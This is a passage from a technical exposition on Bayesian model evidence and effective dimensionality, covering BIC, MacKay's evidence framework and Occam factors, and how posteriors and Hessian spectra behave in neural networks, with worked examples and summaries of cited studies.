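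Once the data determine all k directions, γ is close to k and the slope is close to k/2. The volume term then equals (k/2) ln n plus a constant. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) keeps the (k/2) ln n and drops the constant, so computing it requires only the best fit, the number of weights and the number of data points, with no Hessian.

Rougier and Priebe derive this limit for the linear model but advise against using it, because ln n grows so slowly that n may have to be enormous before the constant is negligible. Suppose the four eigenvalues in the table came from 100 data points. BIC with k = 4 gives a penalty of 9.2 nats, whereas the exact volume term is 3.80. Part of the excess comes from counting the flat direction, but even with k = 3 the penalty is 6.9, which is 3.1 too high. With more data this gap widens slightly and settles at 3.5 nats, a factor of about 33 in the evidence.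 The error cancels if the rival model has the same constant, but usually there is no reason to expect that.

They also point out that replacing the exact penalty with another one amounts to penalising the log evidence by the difference. Anyone who uses BIC should be able to justify that correction, and the usual justification is convenience. More fundamentally, BIC's coefficient of k/2 on ln n is wrong for most neural networks, because the likelihood stays flat in some parameter directions however much data arrives.

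### When γ and the volume term disagree

The two quantities can rank two models in opposite orders. Let a = 1, and suppose one model has a single direction with h = 1,000,000, while another has four directions, each with h = 1.

| Eigenvalues | γ | Volume term (nats) | Share of volume left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 6.9 | 1/1,000 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 1.4 | 1/4 |

The second model is twice as complex as the first when measured by γ, but much simpler when measured by the volume term. If both models fit the data equally well and their fitted weights are equally probable under the prior, the second model's evidence is 250 times as high.

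Both rankings are correct. By the earlier formulas, the expected gap between training and test error is 2σ²γ/n, regardless of how precisely the data locate each determined weight, so the first model should overfit less. The marginal likelihood also depends on that precision. Under the first model's prior, the weight could have taken any of about a thousand distinguishable values, most of which would have produced different data.

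*Bayesian Effective Dimension* (Banerjee, 2025) uses the inequality x/(1 + x) ≤ ln(1 + x), which implies that γ/2 is at most the volume term. A small volume term therefore guarantees a small γ. The converse fails because a single direction can contract arbitrarily far.

### Average fit minus divergence

The split at ŵ has an awkward feature in models with several peaks, where no single setting of the weights represents the posterior well. Hergt and colleagues avoid this by averaging the same identity over the whole posterior:

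ln p(D) = (average of ln p(D | w) over the posterior) − KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, defined as

KL = ∫ p(w | D) ln [p(w | D) / p(w)] dw

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior is the average, over posterior draws, of the log ratio of posterior to prior density. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the posterior equals the prior. The identity holds for every model with a proper prior, including neural networks, and requires neither a Gaussian posterior nor a Hessian. Fowlie notes that both splits are special cases of one formula, which holds for averages over any distribution of weights.

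In the linear model the two splits differ by a simple amount. The deviance result from the previous section implies that the average log likelihood is γ/2 below its value at ŵ. The divergence is smaller than the penalty at ŵ by the same γ/2:

KL = ½ Σ ln(1 + h_i/a) + (a/2)|ŵ|² − γ/2

Whether γ appears as a worse fit or as part of the penalty is therefore a matter of convention, so two papers may report different "complexity penalties" for the same model.

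Hergt and colleagues also use a dimension equal to twice the posterior variance of the log likelihood. For a linear model with a very wide prior, this gives the number of determined directions, as γ does. The two measures differ for partly determined directions. If f is the fraction of variance removed in a direction, that direction adds f to γ but adds f(2 − f) on average to the variance-based count, provided the true weights come from the prior. A half-determined direction therefore counts for 0.75 instead of 0.5. For our four directions, the variance-based count is 2.74, compared with γ = 2.39.

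### A dimension from mutual information

The divergence depends on the observed outputs through |ŵ|². Its average over all the data sets that the model could generate is the mutual information between weights and data. For the linear model, the prior variance 1/a in each direction is the sum of the posterior variance and the variance of ŵ_i across data sets. The average of aŵ_i² is therefore h_i/(h_i + a), and the average of a|ŵ|² is γ. The last two terms of the formula for KL then cancel in the average, leaving the volume term, which is the formula given earlier for mutual information.

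In December 2025 Banerjee proposed turning this into a dimension:

d(n) = 2 × (mutual information) / ln n

The definition of d(n) reverses the BIC limit by inferring a dimension from the growth of the mutual information. In a regular model with k weights, the mutual information grows as (k/2) ln n, so d(n) approaches k. A direction whose curvature grows more slowly than n adds less than one to d(n). If the curvature grows as √n, the direction adds ½ in the limit.

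Unlike γ, mutual information does not change if one replaces the weights by any other one-to-one description of the same functions, as long as the prior is carried over with them. That is a real advantage for networks, where the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. The price is very slow convergence. Taking n = 100 for the original data, our four-direction example gives:

| n | γ | d(n) |
|---|---|---|
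| 100 | 2.39 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.99 | 2.24 |

Both approach 3, but d(n) reaches 2.9 only at about 10³⁰ data points, because it includes the constant that BIC drops, whose contribution shrinks as 1/ln n.

At a fixed n, d(n) is also not a count of directions. For example, a single direction with h/a of a million, measured with 100 data points, has d = 3. Banerjee warns against reading d(n) as the number of identifiable coordinates, and notes that it can fall as data arrive, since ln n may grow faster than the information does. The limit of d(n) also changes if the prior variance changes with n, and it doubles if the variance grows in proportion to n.

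The proposal is most useful where there is no fixed k to recover. Suppose a model has infinitely many directions with h_j/a = n/j² for j = 1, 2, 3, .... As n grows, the data outweigh the prior in more directions, and the mutual information increases roughly as √n instead of ln n. The dimension d(n) is about 5.9 at n = 100 and about 33 at n = 10,000. Banerjee proves more generally that the information grows as a power of n when the eigenvalues fall off as a power of j, and only as a power of ln n when they fall off exponentially.

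### Choosing the prior's width and the noise level

So far we have assumed that a and σ² are known. In practice they rarely are, so MacKay chooses the values that maximise the marginal likelihood.

For a, we differentiate the log evidence. Changing a also moves ŵ, but ŵ already maximises the fit minus (a/2)|w|², so a small movement has no first-order effect. The remaining terms give

−½|ŵ|² + (1/2a) Σ h_i/(h_i + a) = 0

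which is the same as

a|ŵ|² = γ

The best prior variance, 1/a, is |ŵ|²/γ. This is the ordinary estimate of a variance, the sum of squares divided by the number of samples, with γ in place of k as the number of samples. Weights that the data do not determine stay near zero because of the prior, so they give no information about how large weights tend to be and should not be counted. The same equality holds on average when the weights are drawn from the prior. MacKay's rule adjusts the prior until the fitted weights have the size that a typical draw from it would produce.

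For the noise, write the misfit as |y − Φŵ|²/σ², the squared error in units of the noise variance. Differentiating with respect to ln σ² gives

misfit = n − γ

which is the correction for fitted noise from the previous section, now derived from the marginal likelihood. Adding the two conditions gives a|ŵ|² + misfit = n. Each data point thus supplies one unit, which goes either into the structure of the weights or into the noise.

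Since γ and ŵ both depend on a, one has to iterate. One guesses a, fits the weights, computes γ, sets a to γ/|ŵ|² and repeats. In the one-weight model there is a closed answer. With n observations whose average is m, and noise variance 1, the best prior variance is

1/a = m² − 1/n

With nine observations averaging 2, the formula gives 3.89. If they average 0.3, m² is 0.09, which is less than 1/9, so the formula has no positive solution. The evidence then keeps rising as the prior narrows and is highest when the prior variance is zero, which fixes the weight at zero. Noise alone would often produce an average at least as large as 0.3.

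MacKay admits he was uneasy about the procedure at first because it seems to choose the prior after the data have arrived. The proper course is to put a prior on a and average over its values. Using the single best value approximates this average well when the evidence has a sharp peak. MacKay estimates the uncertainty in ln a as √(2/γ), assuming that few eigenvalues lie close to a. The data therefore determine a to within about 10% when γ = 200, but only to within a factor of 2.5 when γ = 2.39, where the approximation becomes doubtful.

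### MacKay's interpolation tests

MacKay tried the method on two small curve-fitting problems, one with data from a curve with sudden changes of slope and the other with data from a smooth curve. He fixed the noise level at its true value and optimised a separately for each model. The candidate models included polynomials, smooth bumps spaced along the x-axis (radial basis functions), splines and small neural networks. Only differences in log evidence within a column are meaningful.

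| Model | Weights, spiky data | Log evidence | Weights, smooth data | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legendre polynomials | 38 | −47 | 11 | 23.8 |
| Gaussian bumps | over 40 | −28.8 | over 50 | 27.1 |
| Cauchy bumps | over 50 | −18.9 | over 50 | 25.7 |
| Splines, best type | over 80 | −5.6 | over 50 | 22.1 |
| Hermite functions | 18 | −66 | 3 | 42.2 |
| Neural network | 25 | −12.6 | 19 | 25.7 |

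For Legendre polynomials, the evidence on the smooth data rose to a peak at 11 coefficients and then declined. MacKay describes the shape as a hill with one steep side. With too few coefficients, every data point adds to the misfit, so the loss in log evidence grows in proportion to n, whereas with too many, the Occam factor causes a loss that grows only as k ln n. Underfitting therefore lowers the evidence much more than excess flexibility does.

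On the spiky data the peak came at 38 coefficients, which looks suspicious because there were only 37 data points. MacKay attributes this to polynomials being a bad model of a curve with corners. The table supports his explanation, since every other model except the Hermite functions had much higher evidence on those data.

Beyond a certain number, by contrast, adding more bumps had almost no effect on the evidence. A bump of fixed width cannot produce a feature much narrower than itself, so packing bumps more densely adds weights without adding new curves. In the formula, doubling the density roughly doubles every non-zero eigenvalue, and doubling *a* cancels the change. A model with 100 bumps can therefore have practically the same volume term as one with 50.

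MacKay had generated the smooth data from a Hermite function with three coefficients. The Hermite model's marginal likelihood was more than a million times higher than that of the alternatives, and it peaked at three coefficients. This is a pleasing result, though it comes from a single data set whose true model was among the candidates.

If the data come from one of the models, with weights drawn from that model's prior, that model's expected log evidence is at least as high as that of any other fixed model. The expected difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over data sets, which cannot be negative. The wrong model can still have higher evidence on individual data sets, and if the true weights are untypical of the prior, its evidence can remain higher until there are enough data. MacKay recommends using the theorem to check software. If a program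 gives a rival model higher average log evidence over many data sets simulated from the true model, the program is wrong.

### Simple functions and few weights

The bumps show that the marginal likelihood does not simply penalise the number of weights. Rasmussen and Ghahramani's *Occam's Razor* made the same point by fitting sums of sines and cosines to 24 noisy observations of a step function. When every frequency had the same prior variance, the evidence peaked at about order 6. When the prior variance was inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency, the evidence levelled off without a peak and the predictions settled as more frequencies were added.

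The difference comes from the volume term. Under the second prior, the high-frequency weights start out so close to zero that the data can hardly narrow them further, so these undetermined directions contribute almost nothing to the volume term. Under the first prior, each new frequency makes typical functions rougher, and the posterior has to exclude most of them to fit the data.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani then kept the order at 200 and varied the rate at which the prior variance fell with frequency. This time the evidence peaked, at an exponent of about 3. They conclude that the penalty depends on the complexity of the functions rather than the number of weights. The large models with the smoother prior also had more sensible error bars. The order-6 model, which had the highest evidence in the first family, predicted with great confidence a dip between two groups of inputs, where there were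 no data.

Murray and Ghahramani (2005), in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, go further and describe a complex model with no weights. They considered nine points on a grid, each with one of two labels, which makes 512 possible data sets, few enough to calculate the evidence for every one. Three of their models were logistic regressions with one, two and three weights. The fourth had no weights and assigned probability 1/512 to every data set.

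The weightless model had the highest evidence on a large range of jumbled data sets, but not on tidy ones where a straight line separates the labels. In that sense it is the least committed of the four. It has no weights whose posterior could contract, so γ and the volume term are both zero, and its low evidence on tidy data comes entirely from poor fit. Complexity can therefore lower the evidence through the fit as well as through the volume term, and comparing volume terms across very different models can mislead.

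Their logistic models also show that a wide prior over weights can unintentionally be quite informative about functions. Each weight had a prior standard deviation of 10. Large weights produce sharp boundaries between the labels, so this prior puts most of its probability on data sets with sharp boundaries.

### The Sure Thing hypothesis

Murray and Ghahramani could have added a model that gives probability 1 to the data set they observed. Its evidence would be 512 times that of the weightless model, and no model could have more. It would have no adjustable weights and therefore no Occam factor. MacKay calls this case the "Sure Thing", a name from the physicist E. T. Jaynes.

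Comparing models requires their prior probabilities as well as their evidence. Suppose a lottery draws one of a million tickets. The hypothesis that the organisers fixed the draw in favour of that ticket gives the result probability 1, while a fair draw gives it one in a million. But before the draw there were a million such hypotheses, one for each ticket, and we have to divide the prior probability of a fixed draw among them. If we divide it equally, each hypothesis gets a millionth of it. This cancels the factor of a million in the evidence, so the result doesn't change the probability that the draw was fair.

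MacKay remarks that nobody seriously proposes models like this. But milder versions are easy to produce by accident. A researcher could train a network, then centre a very narrow prior on the trained weights and compute the marginal likelihood on the same data. The posterior would barely contract from the prior, the volume term would nearly vanish, and the evidence would be close to the best likelihood the network can achieve. Choosing a by maximising the evidence is a very weak form of the same thing, fitting one number instead of k. This is why MacKay averages over a when comparing different kinds of model.

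### MacKay and Gelman on simplicity

The statistician Andrew Gelman has long objected to the use of Occam's razor in statistics. Gelman (2010) calls it "at best an irrelevance" in social science and warns that it can lead people to accept models that lack features the data could have revealed. In the blog post *occam 2* (2012), he adds that a model with more parameters is better if they bring in more information. Gelman does use simple models because they are easier to fit and understand, but he does not count this as evidence for them.

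An earlier post, *Against parsimony, again* (2005), gives the technical reason. Limiting the number of parameters makes sense with least squares or maximum likelihood, where nothing else prevents overfitting. In a hierarchical model, the parameters have a distribution that the data help determine, and this controls overfitting without removing any parameters.

When Gelman complained about the Occam factors in MacKay's textbook, MacKay replied that they agreed. MacKay also wanted very large models and thought it foolish to favour small ones for their own sake. MacKay claimed only that Occam factors arise from ordinary Bayesian calculation, whether or not anyone intends them. MacKay gave the example of a curve model with infinitely many parameters and one number that controls how wiggly the curve is. The wiggliest settings fit the data best, but the most probable setting is less wiggly.

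Gelman accepted that example but still objected to calculations that give a coefficient, say, a 60% probability of being exactly zero. He would rather keep the coefficient and let the prior shrink it.

The formulas in this section partly support this objection. In the one-weight model with 99 observations, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 100 changes the estimate of the weight by about 1%, because the data determine it almost completely under either prior. But it also raises the volume term from 2.3 to 6.9 nats, which divides the evidence for including the weight by 100. A researcher who wants the odds that the weight is zero therefore has to justify the prior's width carefully, though it hardly matters if they only want the estimate.

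Fowlie shows the same sensitivity by using four measurements of a falling object's position to compare a quadratic law with a cubic law, which has one more coefficient. With a prior standard deviation of 50 m/s³ for the extra coefficient, the evidence favours the quadratic law by a factor of about 120. Most of this factor comes from the third measurement, which the quadratic law can predict precisely from the first two but the cubic law cannot. With a standard deviation far below 1 m/s³, the factor is close to 1. The right width depends on what the cubic term represents. The coefficient would have to be tiny for a slow drift in the strength of gravity, but it could be large for the fluttering of a falling sheet of paper.

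## Which weight directions contract in a neural network

Close to any one setting of its weights, a neural network is approximately linear in them. Around a trained network, the posterior therefore contracts much as it does in a linear model, along the directions in which the Hessian has large eigenvalues. Further away, the comparison fails because the curvature changes with the weights and the posterior has many peaks.

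### The linear model inside a network

For w close to the most probable weights ŵ, the network's output at the training input x_j is approximately

f(x_j; w) ≈ f(x_j; ŵ) + J_j(w − ŵ)

where J_j lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. Stacking these rows for all n inputs gives a table J, which takes the place of the feature table Φ. The Hessian of the linearised network is

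G = JᵀJ / σ²

This is the Gauss–Newton matrix, and everything derived for the linear model holds for it. Its eigenvalues are nonnegative, and if the network has one output, at most n of them are positive. Along any direction that J maps to zero, the approximate posterior keeps the full prior variance, as Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*.

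The true Hessian has a second term:

H = G − Σ (y_j − f(x_j; ŵ)) ∇²f(x_j; ŵ) / σ²

where ∇²f is the table of second derivatives of the network's output. The term is zero in a linear model, and also in a network that fits every observation exactly. Otherwise it can make some eigenvalues negative. With a = 1 and h = −0.5, for example, the posterior variance is 1/(−0.5 + 1) = 2, twice the prior variance, and the direction contributes −1 to γ. If h is below −a, the weights are not at a peak of the posterior at all, and the Laplace approximation has no variance to offer.

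There are two further differences from the linear model. J depends on the trained weights, and so on the observed outputs, which Φ did not. And a step along a flat direction of G leaves the training predictions unchanged only to first order, so a long enough step may still change them. (Some directions are flat to second order and bend only at higher orders, which is where the learning coefficient comes in.)

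Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, tested how far the linear picture holds in a language model with 150 million weights, or 168 million with the layers that read and write tokens. After each tenth of training, they replaced the network with its linearisation and the loss with the matching quadratic, using G as the curvature. They trained this substitute for a while, then checked its weights in the real network. At the start of training, the substitute failed almost immediately. From the 90% mark, it predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth for a further 8 to 10% of the training run.

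That is encouraging for anyone who wants to fit a Gaussian around a trained network's weights, but it is an easier test than approximating the posterior. An optimiser takes small steps late in training, whereas a Gaussian posterior needs the quadratic to hold across the full width of the prior in any direction the data don't determine.

### A few steep directions and a long tail

Nobody can store the Hessian of a network with 168 million weights, which has about 28 quadrillion entries. Multiplying it by a vector v is much cheaper, because the product is approximately a difference between two gradients of the loss L:

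Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

The Lanczos method estimates how the eigenvalues are distributed by repeating this multiplication, building each new vector from the previous results. It finds the extreme eigenvalues first and needs many more steps to resolve the small ones.

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) describes measurements from 2016 and 2017 on networks with a few dozen hidden units per layer. The eigenvalues formed a bulk plus a few large outliers, often as many as there were classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports the same pattern, with a large concentration of eigenvalues at zero, in an image classifier with 28 million weights.

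The limited rank of G explains much of that concentration. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, G has at most 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 27.5 million directions have no Gauss–Newton curvature, regardless of the images. The outliers came from G, while most of the bulk's energy came from the second term of the Hessian. A few of the Hessian's eigenvalues were negative even after hundreds of passes through the data.

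The number of outliers also depends on the architecture. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) found that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, pushes the outliers back into the bulk. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) offers an explanation for the whole pattern. A trained network lies close to a more symmetric reference configuration, whose symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero and many others to be equal. Moving from the reference to the trained network breaks the symmetry and spreads the eigenvalues into the observed clusters and outliers.

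For language models, the most detailed measurement is again by Meterez and colleagues. They ran the Lanczos method for 1,200 steps, which took about 750 gigabytes of memory per checkpoint, and could resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. In the runs with small and medium batches, the spectrum had a head of about 8,000 large eigenvalues, roughly the size of the model's vocabulary. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the final layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token. The remaining eigenvalues formed a long tail, with eigenvectors spread over all types of layer in proportion to their number of weights. The tail declined as a power law, with the eigenvalue of G at rank i roughly proportional to 1/i, rather than dropping to zero after a clean gap.

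So the steepest directions in a language model lie mostly in its output layer, and the rest are not concentrated in any particular layer. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, give another reason not to analyze layers separately. They multiplied the Hessian of a model with 0.6 billion weights by random vectors, with and without the coupling between layers. Leaving out the coupling produced an average error of 94% of the size of the correct answer.

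They also measured a model with about 120 billion weights, the largest so far, and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They take these as a sign that the model had not memorised the test text, which came from Wikipedia and may not have been in its training data. Whether or not it was, weights with such curvature are not at a peak of the posterior for that text. The measurement used only ten Lanczos steps. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so ten steps would not resolve those below about 1% of the largest.

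### What "near zero" means for γ

These spectra are usually for the loss averaged over the data, but γ is calculated from the curvature of the summed loss. An eigenvalue of 0.000001 looks like zero in a histogram, but if the average is over 3 billion tokens, as many as Meterez and colleagues used for training, the summed curvature is 3,000. Under a prior with a = 1, the data would determine that direction almost completely. One therefore cannot count the undetermined directions from a plot without knowing n and a.

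The counting argument also does not guarantee that G has a zero eigenvalue here, because a language model with 3 billion training tokens has more observations than weights.

The shape of the tail matters as well. Suppose the eigenvalues fall exactly as 1/i, and the curvature equals a at the millionth direction. Direction i then contributes

h_i / (h_i + a) = 1,000,000 / (1,000,000 + i)

to γ. The first million directions add up to about 0.69 million. The next nine million, each of them less than half determined, add another 1.7 million. In this example most of γ comes from directions in which the prior still outweighs the data, and "a soft count of determined directions" is a rather generous description of it.

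Maddox and colleagues compute only the leading eigenvalues of a large network, reasoning that the others are close to zero and contribute little. That is reasonable if there is a gap below the leading eigenvalues, or if the eigenvalues fall off exponentially, as they do for a trained network in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). If the tail falls off as 1/i, this approximation could miss most of the sum. How much it misses depends on a. The language model's training doesn't determine a value for a, because it used no weight decay and so corresponds to no Gaussian prior.

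For small networks, one can avoid these estimates by analysing the full Hessian. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) describes such an analysis for a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare with each letter shifted by one place in the alphabet. The largest eigenvalue was about 217, and most of the others were near zero.

### Sampling a small network as data arrive

A spectrum describes curvature at only one point, so Maddox and colleagues used sampling to test whether the posterior narrows as the curvature grows. Their network had two hidden layers of 20 tanh units and no bias terms, with a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on every weight. The data came from a curve combining a random cubic, a fixed quartic and sin(4x²), plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

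They ran the No-U-Turn sampler, a standard method for drawing from a posterior, on data sets of increasing size, and kept 2,000 draws after discarding the first 2,000. They then computed the effective dimensionality of the weights' covariance, which is large when the posterior is still wide in many directions, and that of the Hessian at the most probable weights. As the data increased, the effective dimensionality of the covariance fell and that of the Hessian rose, as in their linear regression.

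This is direct evidence that the linear pattern holds in a real, if tiny, network. But it comes from one curve for one network, and it is a trend in a figure, not a test of the formula γ/a. A more serious problem is that the draws cannot have covered the posterior. Reordering the units in each layer and flipping their signs gives about 6.5 × 10⁴⁸ weight settings with exactly the same output and prior probability, and two thousand draws can visit at most two thousand of them. The covariance probably describes the region around one or a few peaks, and the exact posterior covariance could be quite different.

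### Long steps that change nothing

In their other experiment, Maddox and colleagues moved the weights deliberately. They trained a classifier with 2,181 weights on 1,000 points from the Swiss roll, a spiral pattern in the plane. (They describe five hidden layers of 20 units, but 2,181 weights would require six.) The network is small enough that they could compute every eigenvector of the Hessian.

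They then took a random step of length 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the space of the 500 flattest directions. The perturbed network labelled every point as before. A step of 0.1 within the space of the three steepest directions moved the boundary between the classes substantially. They also plotted the loss over random planes within the space of the 2,000 flattest directions, and it looked constant until the steps were much longer than the trained weight vector.

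With 1,000 points and one output, G must have at least 1,181 flat directions, so the low curvature of the 500 flattest is expected. The length of the step is surprising, because linear theory guarantees unchanged training predictions only for infinitesimal steps along these directions. A step of 10 spread over 500 directions moves about 0.45 along each, which is also about the typical size of a trained weight in this network. If the prior's width is close to that size, the test covers the range that the posterior would allow.

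Maddox and colleagues conclude that the undetermined directions contain no additional information about the function, so one could ignore them when averaging over networks. The experiment supports this for spirals, where a thousand points cover the relevant part of the plane and the function can hardly change anywhere without affecting the training predictions. Images, however, have thousands of input dimensions, and a training set does not include most combinations of pixel values. Maddox and colleagues repeated the visualisations for a convolutional network on small photographs, with comparable results. But the valley with separate inputs remains a counterexample to the general claim, since its flat direction had no effect on the training predictions and a large effect elsewhere.

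### A posterior with two peaks

Suppose the prior for a weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and the data leave two possibilities: the weight is close to +2 or close to −2, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The posterior mean is 0 and the posterior variance is

2² + 0.1² = 4.01

Contraction, measured as the loss of variance, is 1 − 4.01 = −3.01. By this measure the data have made the weight more uncertain, although they have ruled out nearly all the values that were likely under the prior. Measuring volume instead gives a sensible answer. Each of the two posterior peaks is a tenth as wide as the prior, so together they occupy a fifth of the prior's volume, and the entropy falls by ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

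Interchangeable hidden units produce this situation automatically. If one unit in a trained network has an incoming weight of +2 and another has −2, the exact posterior for the first unit's weight has a peak at each value. The data may have determined the function precisely and left uncertain only which unit has which weights.

The effect on total variance can be worked out exactly. The Gaussian prior enters the marginal likelihood through the factor (a/2π)^(k/2) exp(−a|w|²/2), so

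d ln p(D) / da = k/2a − ½ (posterior average of |w|²)

At the value of a that maximises the marginal likelihood, the posterior average of |w|² is therefore k/a, which is also the total prior variance. In a tanh network without biases, sign flips make the posterior mean of every weight zero, so the posterior average of |w|² is the total posterior variance. Choosing a by MacKay's method thus makes the total posterior variance in such a network exactly equal to the total prior variance, for any dataset of any size.

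The formula γ/a for the loss of variance thus applies to a single peak. It is consistent with the exact result because the variance lost within each peak reappears as distance between the peaks. Considering only one peak does not harm predictions if the others are copies of it, but otherwise it omits uncertainty about the function.

### The same function with different curvature

The second difficulty arises even with a single peak. Take the network

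f(x) = w₂ relu(w₁x)

where relu leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. Let all inputs be positive, with squares that sum to 1, and let a and the noise variance both be 1. For positive w₁ the output is w₁w₂x, so only the product of the weights matters. Multiplying w₁ by ten and dividing w₂ by ten changes nothing.

The derivatives of the output with respect to w₁ and w₂ are w₂x and w₁x. G therefore has one non-zero eigenvalue, w₁² + w₂², which depends on more than the product w₁w₂.

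| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Function | h | γ | Volume term (nats) | Log prior density, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | −1 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | 0.99 | 2.31 | −50 |

The two networks in the table give the same output for every positive input but have different effective dimensionalities. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling changes the Hessian, and they compare only networks with the same parametrisation. This restriction does not solve the problem, because the two networks in the table have the same parametrisation and differ only in their weights.

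The better reply is that, under the fixed prior, the balanced weights have a density about 2 × 10²¹ times as high as the unbalanced ones (last column), with the same likelihood. The Laplace approximation requires computing γ at the most probable weights, so it never uses the second row. Kobialka and colleagues give the general argument that, for a fixed product, w₁² + w₂² is smallest when the two weights have equal magnitude, so a Gaussian prior always gives the balanced version a higher density. They also prove that, over the whole posterior of a deeper ReLU network without bias terms, adjacent layers with equal numbers of weights have the same average squared length if every weight has the same prior variance.

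I think the reply works, but only for networks trained to the peak of a posterior. It doesn't apply to a γ computed for a network trained without weight decay, where the balance between layers depends on the starting weights and the optimiser. It also fails if someone changes the units of the weights without adjusting the prior to match.

Even at the peak, G and the full Hessian can disagree. Suppose the best-fitting product is 2. Apart from a constant, the negative log posterior is

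½(w₁w₂ − 2)² + ½(w₁² + w₂²)

which has a minimum at (1, 1), because the prior pulls the product down from 2 to 1. The second derivatives there are 2 for each weight and 0 for the pair, so the posterior variance is ½ in every direction and γ is 1. The Gauss–Newton version gives variances of ⅓ and 1, and a γ of 0.67.

G and the full Hessian differ in the direction that makes one weight larger and the other smaller. Under G, the data do not constrain this direction, and the posterior is as wide along it as the prior. But weights with the same product lie on a curve, so moving in a straight line away from (1, 1) in this direction lowers the product and worsens the fit. The full Hessian therefore has a curvature of 1 there. Both are valid approximations to a curved valley, so any γ reported for a network needs to state which one it uses.

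### Weights that look like the prior

Long sampling runs avoid Gaussian approximations. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to ten million samples from the posteriors of small networks and found that the distributions of individual weights look more like the prior as the network grows, an effect they call prior conformity.

One of their examples shows why this is compatible with learning. A linear network with M hidden units computes

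f(x) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_M v_M) x

The network has 2M weights, but its function depends only on the sum in brackets. Suppose the data fix that sum at 1. Each weight still has mean zero and almost its full prior variance, and the covariance between u and v within a unit is 1/M. With a hundred units and a prior variance of 1, their correlation is about 0.01, which would be easy to dismiss as noise, but the hundred covariances add up to 1, the value that determines the function.

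The same thing happened in a regression on measurements of aircraft wing noise, with four hidden layers and 10,000 independent sampling chains. Weights in the middle layers had distributions close to the Gaussian prior, while those in the first and last layers had sharper or multi-peaked ones. The weights were correlated in intricate ways, so the data had still affected the posterior. In networks with one hidden layer, Kobialka and colleagues also looked for groups of units that duplicate each other on the training inputs. They found such redundancy in nearly every draw, and it became more common in larger networks. Flat directions therefore occur throughout the posterior of these networks, not only at the point where an optimiser stops.

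### Agreement about functions

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) is the most computationally intensive study of a realistic network. It used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through weight space like a particle sliding over a landscape and in the long run samples the exact posterior. One network was a 20-layer image classifier trained on 40,960 small photographs, and the other classified film reviews. Each draw for the image classifier took about 70,000 gradient evaluations on the full data set. The whole run used as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

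They ran three chains from different starting points and compared them using R-hat, a statistic that is close to 1 when each chain has about the same spread as all the chains combined. For predicted probabilities on test data, R-hat was below 1.1 in 91% of cases for photographs and 98% for reviews. It was also below 1.1 for most individual weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space even though they reached much the same distribution over functions.

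R-hat measures whether the chains give a prediction a similar spread, and that spread can be large, so this result does not show contraction. For some test photographs, the probability of the correct label moved back and forth between near 1 and near 0 within a single chain. The posterior was still uncertain about those photographs, even with 40,960 training examples.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that the prior tends to set the scale of the posterior over the weights in large networks. They tuned the sampler on that assumption, and it performed well. The accuracy of the averaged predictions changed little over a wide range of prior variances. The prior variance determines how much variance the weights can lose, so two networks can differ greatly in how much their weights contract and still predict about equally well.

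The undetermined directions may still matter for unusual inputs. On ordinary test photographs, averaging over the posterior beat an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects, it did worse than all the compared methods that needed less computation, and when the damage was severe, it did worse than a single ordinary network. Artificially narrowing the posterior helped considerably. These results would be expected if predictions on damaged images depend on combinations of weights that clean images did not constrain, but the results alone do not prove that this is the cause.

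### When the predictions contract

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, asked whether predictions become more certain as networks and data sets grow. They made most of the problem exactly solvable by giving the last layer's weights a Gaussian prior and restricting the inner weights to a finite number of settings chosen in advance. For each setting, the inner layers compute fixed features, which leaves a Bayesian linear model with a known posterior and marginal likelihood. The full prediction is an average over the settings, weighted by marginal likelihood.

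They first drew 200,000 settings at random for a network with one hidden layer. In the cases they plotted, the predictions were narrower than under the prior but often had several separate peaks, because different inner weights fit the training data about equally well and disagreed at the test input. With ten input dimensions, up to 98% of the settings kept a noticeable share of the probability. With more input dimensions, and about as many data points as hidden units, a single setting often took nearly all of it. This may be because 200,000 random settings are too few to contain a second good one, rather than because the posterior contracted strongly.

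Fisher and Marzouk constructed 1,000 settings that all have the same, nearly optimal marginal likelihood. The settings differ by more than swaps and rescalings, so they can give different predictions for new inputs, and they did. When Fisher and Marzouk then increased the number of data points, hidden units and input dimensions in fixed proportion, the variance of the predictions grew rather than contracting.

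This is less paradoxical than it sounds, because the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the number of data points when the inputs and hidden units grow in proportion to the data. With 70 data points, 70 hidden units and 100 inputs, the network has 7,070 weights, or 101 per data point. Multiplying all three by ten gives 700,700 weights, or 1,001 per data point. Fisher and Marzouk add that this growth did not guarantee the outcome, since the extra weights might only have added more copies of the same functions.

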